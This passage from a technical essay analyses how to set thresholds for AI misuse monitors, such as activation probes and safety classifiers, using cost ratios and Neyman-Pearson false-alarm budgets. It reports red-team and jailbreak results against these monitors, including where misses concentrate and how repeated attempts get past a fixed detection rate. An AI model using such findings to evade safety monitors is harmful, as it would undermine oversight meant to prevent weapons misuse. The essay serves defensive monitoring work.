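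A fixed set can include harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by replaying recorded attacks that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. Of the 15,507 attacks, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of these before the answer ended, which lowered the rate of unflagged successes to 0.56%. That rate is so low partly because it is a share of all the attacks, including those that Beam had resisted on its own. The probe missed 6.8% of the attacks that had succeeded.

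The attacks covered 88 harmful behaviours. For 16 of them, at least one attack succeeded without being flagged, down from 77 without the probe. If the 87 misses had been spread at random, with equal numbers of attacks on each behaviour, about 55 behaviours would have had at least one. The misses were therefore concentrated on a few behaviours, where an attacker's chances were much better than 0.56%. The attacker also received no feedback from the probe, whereas someone attacking the deployed system would see which attempts it blocked and could adjust.

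Red-teaming against a live system includes this feedback. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave participants eight questions about weapons and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found one such vulnerability in the production system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. For the older design, they found 13 in 695,000, a rate of 0.019. With only one success, the true rate for the production system could be as high as 0.028, so chance alone could explain the improvement. The researchers had also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns.

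A rate this low does not mean that the monitor catches nearly every harmful request. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming missed 6.9% of a fixed set of attacks that had worked against an early version of the classifiers. In a separate public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on one question, but only four answered all eight, after an average of 50 hours.

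How much effort a bypass takes depends on who is trying. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got Anthropic's two-stage system, which had no probe, to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, an automated red-teaming system has since matched or beaten the best human submission on all eight questions for each of three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties took weeks to months. Safety estimates based on hours of human effort may therefore be badly out of date.

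None of these tests accounts for periods when the monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in coverage. Every harmful request in unmonitored traffic is a missed detection, regardless of how accurate the classifier is.

### The expected harm of one miss

A miss does harm only if the model answers, the answer helps, and nobody stops the user in time. Roughly,

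expected harm = *a* × *u* × (1 − *r*) × *S*

where *a* is the chance that the model complies, *u* is the amount by which its answer raises the user's chance of success, *r* is the chance that someone intervenes before the harm occurs, and *S* is the harm if the project succeeds.

The model's refusal training lowers *a*, though a jailbreak that defeats the monitor may defeat this training too. Jailbreaks can also make the model less competent, which lowers *u*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. The difference suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

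The value of *u*, often called uplift, also depends on what help is available elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before then could have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

In biology, uplift seems to have grown. In early 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. By September 2026, WDBO had reported that Anthropic could no longer give its earlier assurance about known bioweapons.

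Later detection helps most when a harmful project takes a long time. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report assumes that a weapons project needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. During that time, slower, stronger classifiers can review past traffic, and staff can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days. The company expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

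*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of total harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers record how many they can get answered in a given time. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, then compares the total time with estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying.

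Suppose 100 people a year begin a harmful project, and everyone who persists long enough succeeds. Without AI, the project takes 40 weeks, and two people persist. With an unguarded model, it takes ten weeks, and 20 persist. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 weeks, the project takes 30 weeks, and four persist. The safeguards therefore reduce the number of additional successes due to AI from 18 a year to two, even though everyone who persists eventually gets past the monitor. In this example, a miss matters because it saves the attacker time.

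The true harm will be greater than the estimate if real attackers are more skilled than the red team, or if their requests get through more easily. The estimate also depends on how long attackers persist, and nobody has good data on that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

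### The argument from catastrophic severity

Some people argue that an operator should accept almost any number of false alarms because some misses could lead to a catastrophe, a false alarm does little harm, lowering the threshold prevents some of the dangerous misses, and the operator should minimise expected harm.

Preventing a few misses can justify many false alarms. In the earlier example, suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. This prevents 50 misses and adds about 400,000 false alarms, or 8,000 for each miss prevented. If a false alarm costs $1 and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, the change is worthwhile if each prevented miss would have had at least a 1 in 1.25 billion chance of causing the catastrophe.

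A missed detection might lead to a catastrophe in a few fields, such as biological weapons, but a missed insult could not. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a reason to set a strict threshold for a bioweapons probe, but not for most other probes. Even for weapons, nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe per miss is above or below one in a billion. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk are not currently feasible. An operator unwilling to guess the chance could cap the miss rate directly, but would still have to justify the cap.

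Most false alarms cost little, but some block work that prevents harm. Anthropic notes that defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, and that security professionals have long believed defenders gain more from disclosure than attackers do. If one false alarm in 10,000 caused a loss of $100,000, the average cost would rise from $1 to about $11. The break-even chance would then be about 1 in 114 million, which is still tiny, so the argument is weaker but still holds.

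The premise about the lower threshold is more doubtful, because preventing 50 misses does not necessarily stop 50 attackers. If the monitor detects 95% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 88% if it detects 90%. After 100 attempts, the chance is above 99% at either rate, and the most dangerous users may well be the most persistent.

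Better training can catch more attacks while adding fewer false alarms. Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks and tested it on later ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These results are only weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect attacks unlike those in the data.

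An operator trying to minimise expected harm also has to count the value of the whole service. If the operator ignores that value, the same argument supports blocking every request or never releasing the model. In its 2025 report, Anthropic rejects measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits", yet its first biology classifier for Fable 5 came close to blocking every biology request.

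## Choosing a threshold from costs

An operator who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can calculate where to set the threshold. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs, which are the harm from each type of error, the base rate, and scores that behave like probabilities.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake only if the exchange is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Letting the exchange through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs *p* × c_FN on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

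(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is *r* times as bad, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + *r*). That is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, and about 0.1% when a miss is 1,000 times as bad, which means the system should flag even exchanges that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. At this threshold there are 1,000 benign exchanges for each harmful one, so the false alarms from flagging them all are together as bad as the one miss that flagging prevents.

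Machine learning researchers usually cite *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) for this rule, but the idea is much older. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff et al., 2025) takes its cost model from a 1922 article on weather warnings. Radar engineers developed a version called signal detection theory in the 1950s, and psychologists later used it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

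Signal detection theory states the rule in terms of a likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times as likely a score is for a harmful exchange as for a benign one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm before seeing the score, π / (1 − π), by *L* to get the odds afterwards. The cost rule requires those odds to exceed c_FP / c_FN, so the system should raise an alarm when

*L* > (c_FP × (1 − π)) / (c_FN × π)

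With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. The rarity of harmful exchanges raises the threshold, and the high cost of a miss lowers it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who almost never sees a bomb but must not miss one. Landy adds that people are bad at choosing the best threshold when one outcome is very rare, which is a good reason to calculate it.

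Correct decisions can also have costs, so Elkan's full formula replaces c_FP with the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correctly letting a benign exchange through, and c_FN with the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct alarm. The second difference matters a lot for misuse. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, but 90% of that harm would happen anyway because blocked users get the same help from another model. A correct alarm then prevents only 100 units, and the probability threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The formula also assumes only two actions, so a system that can warn, reroute or block needs more than one threshold.

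### Correcting for balanced training data

If a probe's scores are accurate for a training set with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, the odds *s* / (1 − *s*) equal the likelihood ratio, because the odds before seeing the score were even. A likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to a score of 10/11, or 0.91. The operator in the example should therefore flag exchanges that score above 0.91, even though an exchange in real traffic with that score has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

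| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above this true probability | Score threshold at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | Score threshold at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A tenfold error in the base rate has the same effect on the score threshold as a tenfold error in the cost ratio, so a careful estimate of the base rate matters as much as a careful estimate of the costs.

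For other training mixes, let π′ be the share of harmful examples in the training data. The threshold for the logit *z* is

*z* > ln((1 − π) / π) − ln(c_FN / c_FP) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′))

In the example, the first two terms are 9.2 and 6.9, and the last term is zero for balanced data, so the threshold is a logit of 2.3. With ten benign training examples for each harmful one, the last term is −2.3 and the threshold is a logit of 0, or a score of 0.5. A developer could therefore choose a training mix that makes 0.5 the right threshold. Elkan advises against this for the classifiers he studied, because changing the mix had little useful effect on what they learned. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

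The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign exchanges differ between training and use, and that the exchanges within each class look the same. Probe training sets often break this assumption. Their benign examples may include many prompts chosen because they resemble attacks, while most real traffic is about ordinary topics such as cooking or spreadsheets. A score of 0.91 could then be much stronger evidence of harm in real traffic than in training, or weaker evidence if real attacks are unlike the synthetic ones used in training. The operator can't determine which from the two base rates alone.

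### What happens when scores are not probabilities

The cost rule gives the best threshold only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 1% of the exchanges it gives a 1% chance of harm are harmful. If a probe understates the odds of harm by a factor of five and uses a threshold meant for a cost ratio of 1,000, it raises alarms as if a miss were only 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

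Raw probe scores can be badly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on four open language models to tell whether a medical answer was correct. They sorted the scores into ten bins and compared the scores in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were correct. The average gap was 0.341; a gap below 0.05 usually counts as good. Half of the answers were correct in both training and test data, so a changed base rate cannot explain the gap.

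Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities on held-out examples, reduced the gap to 0.135. With only about 100 test examples spread over ten bins, much of the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the best cutoff also shifted with the writing style of the question, and a single curve cannot correct for that.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes' scores were mostly too low compared with the reference ratings, which came from the language model GPT-4o. The error varied between datasets and was especially large for conversations about mental health. An operator who applied the cost rule to such scores would miss more high-stakes conversations than intended, and by a different amount for each kind of conversation.

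Further training can also spoil a working threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied language models that predict the outcomes of actions, using a threshold to decide which actions to allow. For a cost ratio of three, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.23 on held-out data, close to the 0.25 that the cost rule gives. After they trained the model further with the Bradley-Terry method, which learns from pairwise comparisons, wrongly rejected actions rose from 1.7% to about 13% under the old threshold. Rechoosing the threshold on held-out data moved it to between 0.42 and 0.46 and removed the loss.

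That remedy works more generally. An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can try every threshold on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to recalibrating the model. The method only needs harmful exchanges to mostly score above benign ones, but it can't repair a bad ranking. In the Bradley-Terry experiments, the further-trained model was also worse at choosing between actions, a task that involved no threshold.

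Checking calibration near the threshold is harder than checking it on average. If about one exchange in 1,000 is harmful at the threshold, a reviewer has to label around 10,000 real exchanges with similar scores to find ten harmful ones. On balanced test data, a few hundred examples with scores near 0.91 would be enough to check whether harmful examples outnumber benign ones by ten to one. But an operator who uses balanced data has to rely on an estimate of the base rate and on the test examples resembling real traffic.

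### The weights behind a Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on benign security questions, and 5 for misses. They explain that attacks are very rare, that the probe should almost never flag ordinary prompts, and that occasional alarms on benign security questions are acceptable.

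It would be easy to conclude from these weights that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and a rate of 1% means far more benign exchanges than harmful ones. With false-alarm rate *F* and miss rate *M*, the expected cost per exchange is

c_FP × (1 − π) × *F* + c_FN × π × *M*

The weight of 50 therefore stands for c_FP × (1 − π), and the weight of 5 for c_FN × π. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

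c_FN / c_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 0.1 × 9,999, so a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The figure would be about 100 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 10,000 at 1 in 100,000. Kramár and colleagues give no base rate for Gemini's traffic, so the cost ratio behind their threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold, because the data used to choose the threshold contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. Benign security questions appeared only in training and in the final test, so false alarms on them counted when the researchers compared finished probes but not when they set each probe's threshold.

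In an earlier version of the work, the weight for misses was 1 instead of 5. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that implies that a miss costs 200 false alarms. The researchers changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. They published both sets of results, which for their chosen probe design were:

| | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| **False alarms** | | |
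| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Benign security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Benign security conversations | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| **Misses** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Very long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 69.61% |

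Suppose the service handles 10 million short prompts, 1,000 of them attacks. Reducing the weight for misses makes the requirement for an alarm stricter, which avoids about 49,000 false alarms but adds about 81 misses, or roughly 600 fewer false alarms per extra miss. The change is therefore an improvement only if a miss is less bad than about 600 false alarms. The two weights treat a miss as 200 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and 600 lies between them, as expected.

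If the attacks are like those from automated red-teaming, the same reduction in false alarms adds about 270 misses. It is then worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 180 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with about 930 times for known jailbreaks. An operator who picks a threshold using simple attacks may therefore be accepting a much worse trade-off against skilled attackers.

The two columns may also describe different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so the weights influenced the choice of probe as well as its threshold. The weights also affected how the monitors ranked. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no adjustable threshold and made the same errors under both weightings, but it had the lowest weighted test error of all the monitors when misses had a weight of 5 and ranked eighth when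 they had a weight of 1.

### When nobody knows the costs

In some businesses the costs are easy to estimate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service system that uses an internal feature of a language model to detect draft replies that confuse two names. Errors occur in 2% of queries. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and an unnecessary check by a senior agent costs $0.42. The cost ratio is 119, so the system should flag any draft with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

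The cheapest option in that example was a high threshold on the feature, even though a high cost ratio normally favors a low one. It saved 99.1% of the cost of having no monitor, because the feature separated the two classes so well that almost no errors fell below the threshold. The remaining cost was about $9 per 1,000 queries, less than the cost of a single miss. When the researchers raised the error rate to 20%, adding a second, noisier detector became worthwhile.

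Misuse monitors have no set costs for missed detections and false alarms. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) argues that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that experts often can't supply them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formula that weighs the benefit of detection against the cost of false alarms, but uses a limit on false alarms instead, because its experiments did not measure the cost of a false review or block.

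An operator often needs only a rough range for how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. In the Gemini comparison, anyone who puts this ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 for short attacks should prefer the weight of 5. Someone whose range is 100 to 1,000 needs to narrow it before choosing. If the true ratio is 300, choosing the weight of 5 makes the total cost about 35% higher than necessary. If it is 10,000, choosing the weight of 1 makes the total cost about 82% higher than necessary.

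Flores and colleagues extend this kind of sensitivity analysis to choosing between models, by averaging each model's expected cost over a plausible range of thresholds. Their example is preventive treatment for breast cancer, where the recommended risk threshold varies from 1.66% to 3%. A model they adjusted for a 2% threshold did worst over all possible thresholds but best within that range.

When the range of cost ratios is wide, the result depends on how the average is weighted. Ratios from 100 to 10,000 correspond to probability thresholds from about 1% down to 0.01%, and weighting those thresholds evenly puts half the weight on ratios below about 200. Flores and colleagues also provide a version that weights the log-odds evenly, so that ratios from 100 to 1,000 count as much as those from 1,000 to 10,000. For rare and serious harms, this is usually closer to what people mean when they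 say they are unsure of the cost.

Another option Feng and colleagues mention is to set the cost ratio equal to the number of benign cases per harmful one. For a probe trained on balanced data, this puts the threshold back at 0.5. It also makes the cost of a miss depend on how rare attacks are, although the choice looks neutral. If attacks became ten times rarer, each missed attack would count ten times as much, though it would do no more harm.

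### Costs that people don't share

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if the operator declines to name one. Some people object to naming a ratio because the errors have no common unit. A student's lost afternoon and a death from a poisoning differ in kind, so a ratio between them can seem arbitrary or offensive. But the operator still has to put the threshold somewhere. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) likewise argues that officials' existing procedures for airport screening contain implicit assumptions about the trade-off, which may not be acceptable to everyone affected.

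An operator's choice between two neighbouring thresholds implies how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm, given the base rate of harmful sessions. Raising the Beam probe's limit on false alarms from 1% to 5% cut its miss rate on deployment sessions from 27.3% to 7.5%. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the probe's false-alarm rate equals the limit at each setting, the looser setting adds about 2,000 false alarms for each miss it prevents. An operator who stays at 1% is therefore acting as if a miss is less than 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With many closely spaced thresholds, the operator can calculate the same ratio from the slope of the ROC curve and the base rate.

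The number may surprise the people who chose the threshold. They may not hold the view it implies, since they may have inherited the threshold or set it to limit computing costs, but they now have a definite figure to defend or change. Scurich and colleagues provide an example. In a training exercise, they pick the cutoff that maximizes the sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases correctly passed. This is the best choice only if the cost ratio equals the number of harmless cases per harmful one, the same assumption that Feng and colleagues mention.

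A harder problem is that different people bear the two costs. False alarms affect biologists and security professionals, while a successful attack mostly hurts people who have never used the service. The operator loses revenue from false alarms and, unless courts or regulators intervene, may lose little from a miss. Its ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost could therefore be much lower than the public's. Even people who face the same risks can disagree. Flores and colleagues note that prostate cancer patients may agree on the value of survival but differ over how bad the side effects of treatment are.

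An operator can calculate a threshold from each group's cost ratio and compare the results. If the thresholds are nearly the same, the groups' disagreement has little practical effect. If they differ widely, the calculation shows how many extra misses or false alarms each group would have to accept, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group's losses.

Part of the disagreement may disappear if the operator stops assigning the same cost to errors in every exchange. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs $20, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%. An operator can likewise set different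 thresholds for different fields, so that people who object to strict blocking in one field don't have to oppose it in the others.

All these calculations treat the traffic as fixed, although attackers respond to the threshold. Airport screeners in the United States deal with this partly by randomizing checks. According to Scurich and colleagues, passengers with a better risk score are more likely to get a quicker check, but none is guaranteed one. Kramár and colleagues warn against randomness in misuse monitors, because an attacker can resend the same request until it gets through, which a passenger can't easily do. A cost ratio that treats every exchange as a separate event will therefore tend to be wrong.

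## Fixing a false-alarm budget: the Neyman-Pearson approach

An operator who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss may still know how many the service can bear. A review team can read only so many cases a day, for instance, or a company may decide to block no more than one harmless exchange in 2,000. The operator can write this limit as a budget, α, and look for the rule that makes the detection rate *D* as high as possible while the false-alarm rate *F* stays within it:

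maximise *D* subject to *F* ≤ α

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took this approach when they set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and so did Alfano and colleagues when they limited false alarms to 1% and 5% of benign sessions. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the problem in 1933 for tests that decide between two hypotheses. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), nobody applied their solution to classification until the 21st century.

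### The best rule for a given budget

The solution uses the same likelihood ratio, *L*, as the cost rule and flags every exchange whose *L* is above a fixed cutoff. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if the cutoff uses up the whole false-alarm budget, no other rule within the budget detects a larger share of harmful exchanges.

The proof compares this rule, with cutoff *c*, to any other rule that keeps to the same budget. Suppose the other rule leaves out some exchanges that the first one flags, making up 0.2% of benign traffic, and flags others instead. The omitted exchanges all have likelihood ratios above *c*, so they make up more than *c* × 0.2% of harmful traffic. The replacements can make up at most 0.2% of benign traffic without exceeding the budget, and their ratios are at most *c*, so they make up at most *c* × 0.2% of harmful traffic. The swap therefore cannot raise the detection rate.

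Suppose, for example, that benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at score *x* is then e²ˣ⁻², which rises with *x*, so the best rule is a single threshold. Under a 1% false-alarm budget, the threshold is 2.33, the score that 1% of benign exchanges exceed. Harmful exchanges exceed it 37% of the time.

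| Budget α | Threshold | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Implied cost ratio at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 3.6 | 2,750 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 14 | 700 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 65 | 150 |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 10% | 98 | 100 |

This imaginary probe has an AUROC of 0.92, which looks respectable, but with a budget of 0.05% it misses nine harmful exchanges in ten.

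The lemma concerns the true likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for real traffic, so a probe's score serves as a stand-in. If the ratio always rises with the score, a single threshold makes the best use of that score, though a better probe could detect more within the same budget. But when harmful scores are much more spread out than benign ones, the ratio can also be high at very low scores, and a single threshold will miss the harmful content there.

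### The cost ratio behind a budget

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the false-alarm rate *F* and the detection rate *D*. Huang (2026) calculates the two increases in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*. *F* rises by the shift times the density of benign scores at the threshold, and *D* rises by the shift times the density of harmful scores there. The extra detection per extra false alarm is therefore the harmful density divided by the benign density, which is the likelihood ratio at the threshold and the slope of the ROC curve at that point.

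Rearranging the cost rule then gives the cost ratio that a budget implies:

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / (π × *L*)

An operator who uses the probe in the table with a 1% false-alarm budget treats one miss as being as bad as about 700 false alarms. Tightening the budget to 0.05% lowers that ratio to about 100. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend a budget when people can't agree on costs, but the operator should still work out the ratio a budget implies before committing to it.

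The link also helps with more than two classes. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) turns limits on several kinds of error into a cost-sensitive learning problem. However, Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that there may be no classifier that meets all the limits at once.

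Unlike a threshold set by a cost ratio, the threshold that meets a 1% false-alarm budget stays the same when the base rate of attacks changes, because *F* is a share of benign exchanges only. This helps when the mix of examples in the data is misleading. In *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) classified Sina Weibo posts about strikes, many of which Chinese censorship removes. Ordinary classifiers, which minimise total errors, missed 67% to 100% of the posts about real strikes. When the researchers limited that error to 20%, the same methods missed 15% to 20%.

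A fixed threshold is a drawback when the base rate really changes. Suppose attacks become ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, and the operator still considers a miss 700 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule would lower the threshold in the example to about 1.2, which would flag 12% of benign exchanges and detect 79% of harmful ones. Under the 1% budget, detection would stay at 37% until someone revised the budget.

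### Why matching the observed rate to the budget fails

Choosing the lowest threshold that flags no more than α of a sample of benign exchanges does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate within the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method in a simulation with the same two bell curves as above. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, with about half of the examples benign, and set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign examples. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

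The observed rate is an estimate, and the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below. Small budgets make the problem worse because the threshold depends on only a few examples. With 1,000 benign exchanges and a budget of 0.1%, this method allows one alarm in the sample. The true rate will exceed the budget about 74% of the time and be more than double it about 41% of the time.

Developers add a further bias if they set the threshold on the training data. Training favours weights that happen to suit that sample, so error rates tend to be lower there than on new data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers fitted to get 95% of one class right averaged less than 95% on new data. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that neural networks for screening chemical compounds could break their error limits in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their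 overall accuracy was high.

Huang estimates the bias by repeatedly splitting the training data in half, then corrects the threshold. This avoids setting data aside, which matters in a cancer study with few patients. Probe developers usually have plenty of benign text, so they can keep some of it out of training instead.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li call their solution an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses the budget α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α. The algorithm then runs in four steps.

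1. Split the benign examples into two parts at random, and train the probe on the first part together with the harmful examples.
2. Score the *n* benign examples in the second part, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each position *k* in the list, calculate *v*(*k*), the chance that a threshold at the *k*th score would break the budget.
4. Take the first position for which *v*(*k*) is no more than δ. The score there is the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm on anything strictly above it.

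To see where *v*(*k*) comes from, imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly α of all benign exchanges exceed. Each held-out example has a chance of 1 − α of scoring below it. A threshold at the *k*th score breaks the budget only if that score is below the ideal threshold, which means that at least *k* of the *n* examples are below it. The binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, gives the chance of this:

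*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples out of *n*. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the developer trained the probe. It assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the same benign traffic that the monitor will face, which is hard to ensure when many come from the same conversation.

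With a false-alarm budget of 1%, a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 held-out examples, the algorithm sets the threshold at the 996th-lowest score, which has a 2.9% chance of exceeding the budget. It rejects the 995th because the chance there is 6.6%, above the tolerance. Four held-out examples score above the chosen threshold, whereas matching the observed rate to the budget would have allowed ten. This caution reduces detection, but the loss shrinks as the sample grows. The last column of the table gives the detection rate for the two bell curves at the average false-alarm rate, compared with 37% at the ideal 1% threshold.

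| Held-out benign examples | Alarms allowed among them | Average true false-alarm rate | Detection at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| 100,000 | about 950 | 0.95% | 36% |

A developer can also repeat the procedure with several random splits and flag anything that at least half of the resulting classifiers flag. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, this kept false alarms under control and lowered the miss rate. Probes need little computation, so running several would be practical.

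### How many benign examples a budget needs

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest held-out score. It breaks the budget only if all *n* examples score below the ideal threshold, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this is more than δ, no position in the list will do. The operator therefore needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

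*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With a tolerance of 5%, the minimum is 59 held-out examples for a 5% budget, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. The minimum is approximately three divided by the budget.

A chatbot company can easily collect this many cases, but a research project may struggle to. Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for setting a probe's threshold on ST-WebAgentBench, a test for agents that use web software. Even a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29, so there was no valid threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly did not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

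Tong, Xia and colleagues avoid the umbrella algorithm's minimum sample size by assuming that both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, which lets them calculate a threshold from estimated means and variances. They apply this to a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases in the class whose error rate they want to limit, where the umbrella algorithm would need 59. The assumption is riskier for a probe with a 0.05% false-alarm budget, because the threshold then depends on the far tail of the distribution, where there may be no data to check the assumption.

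Having the minimum number of benign examples guarantees a finite threshold, but it doesn't guarantee useful detection. With 5,990 benign examples, an operator can certify a 0.05% budget for the imaginary probe, but the ideal threshold for that budget detects only 10% of harmful exchanges. More benign data would bring the detection rate closer to 10%. Detecting more than that requires a better probe or a looser budget.

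### Tied scores and random decisions

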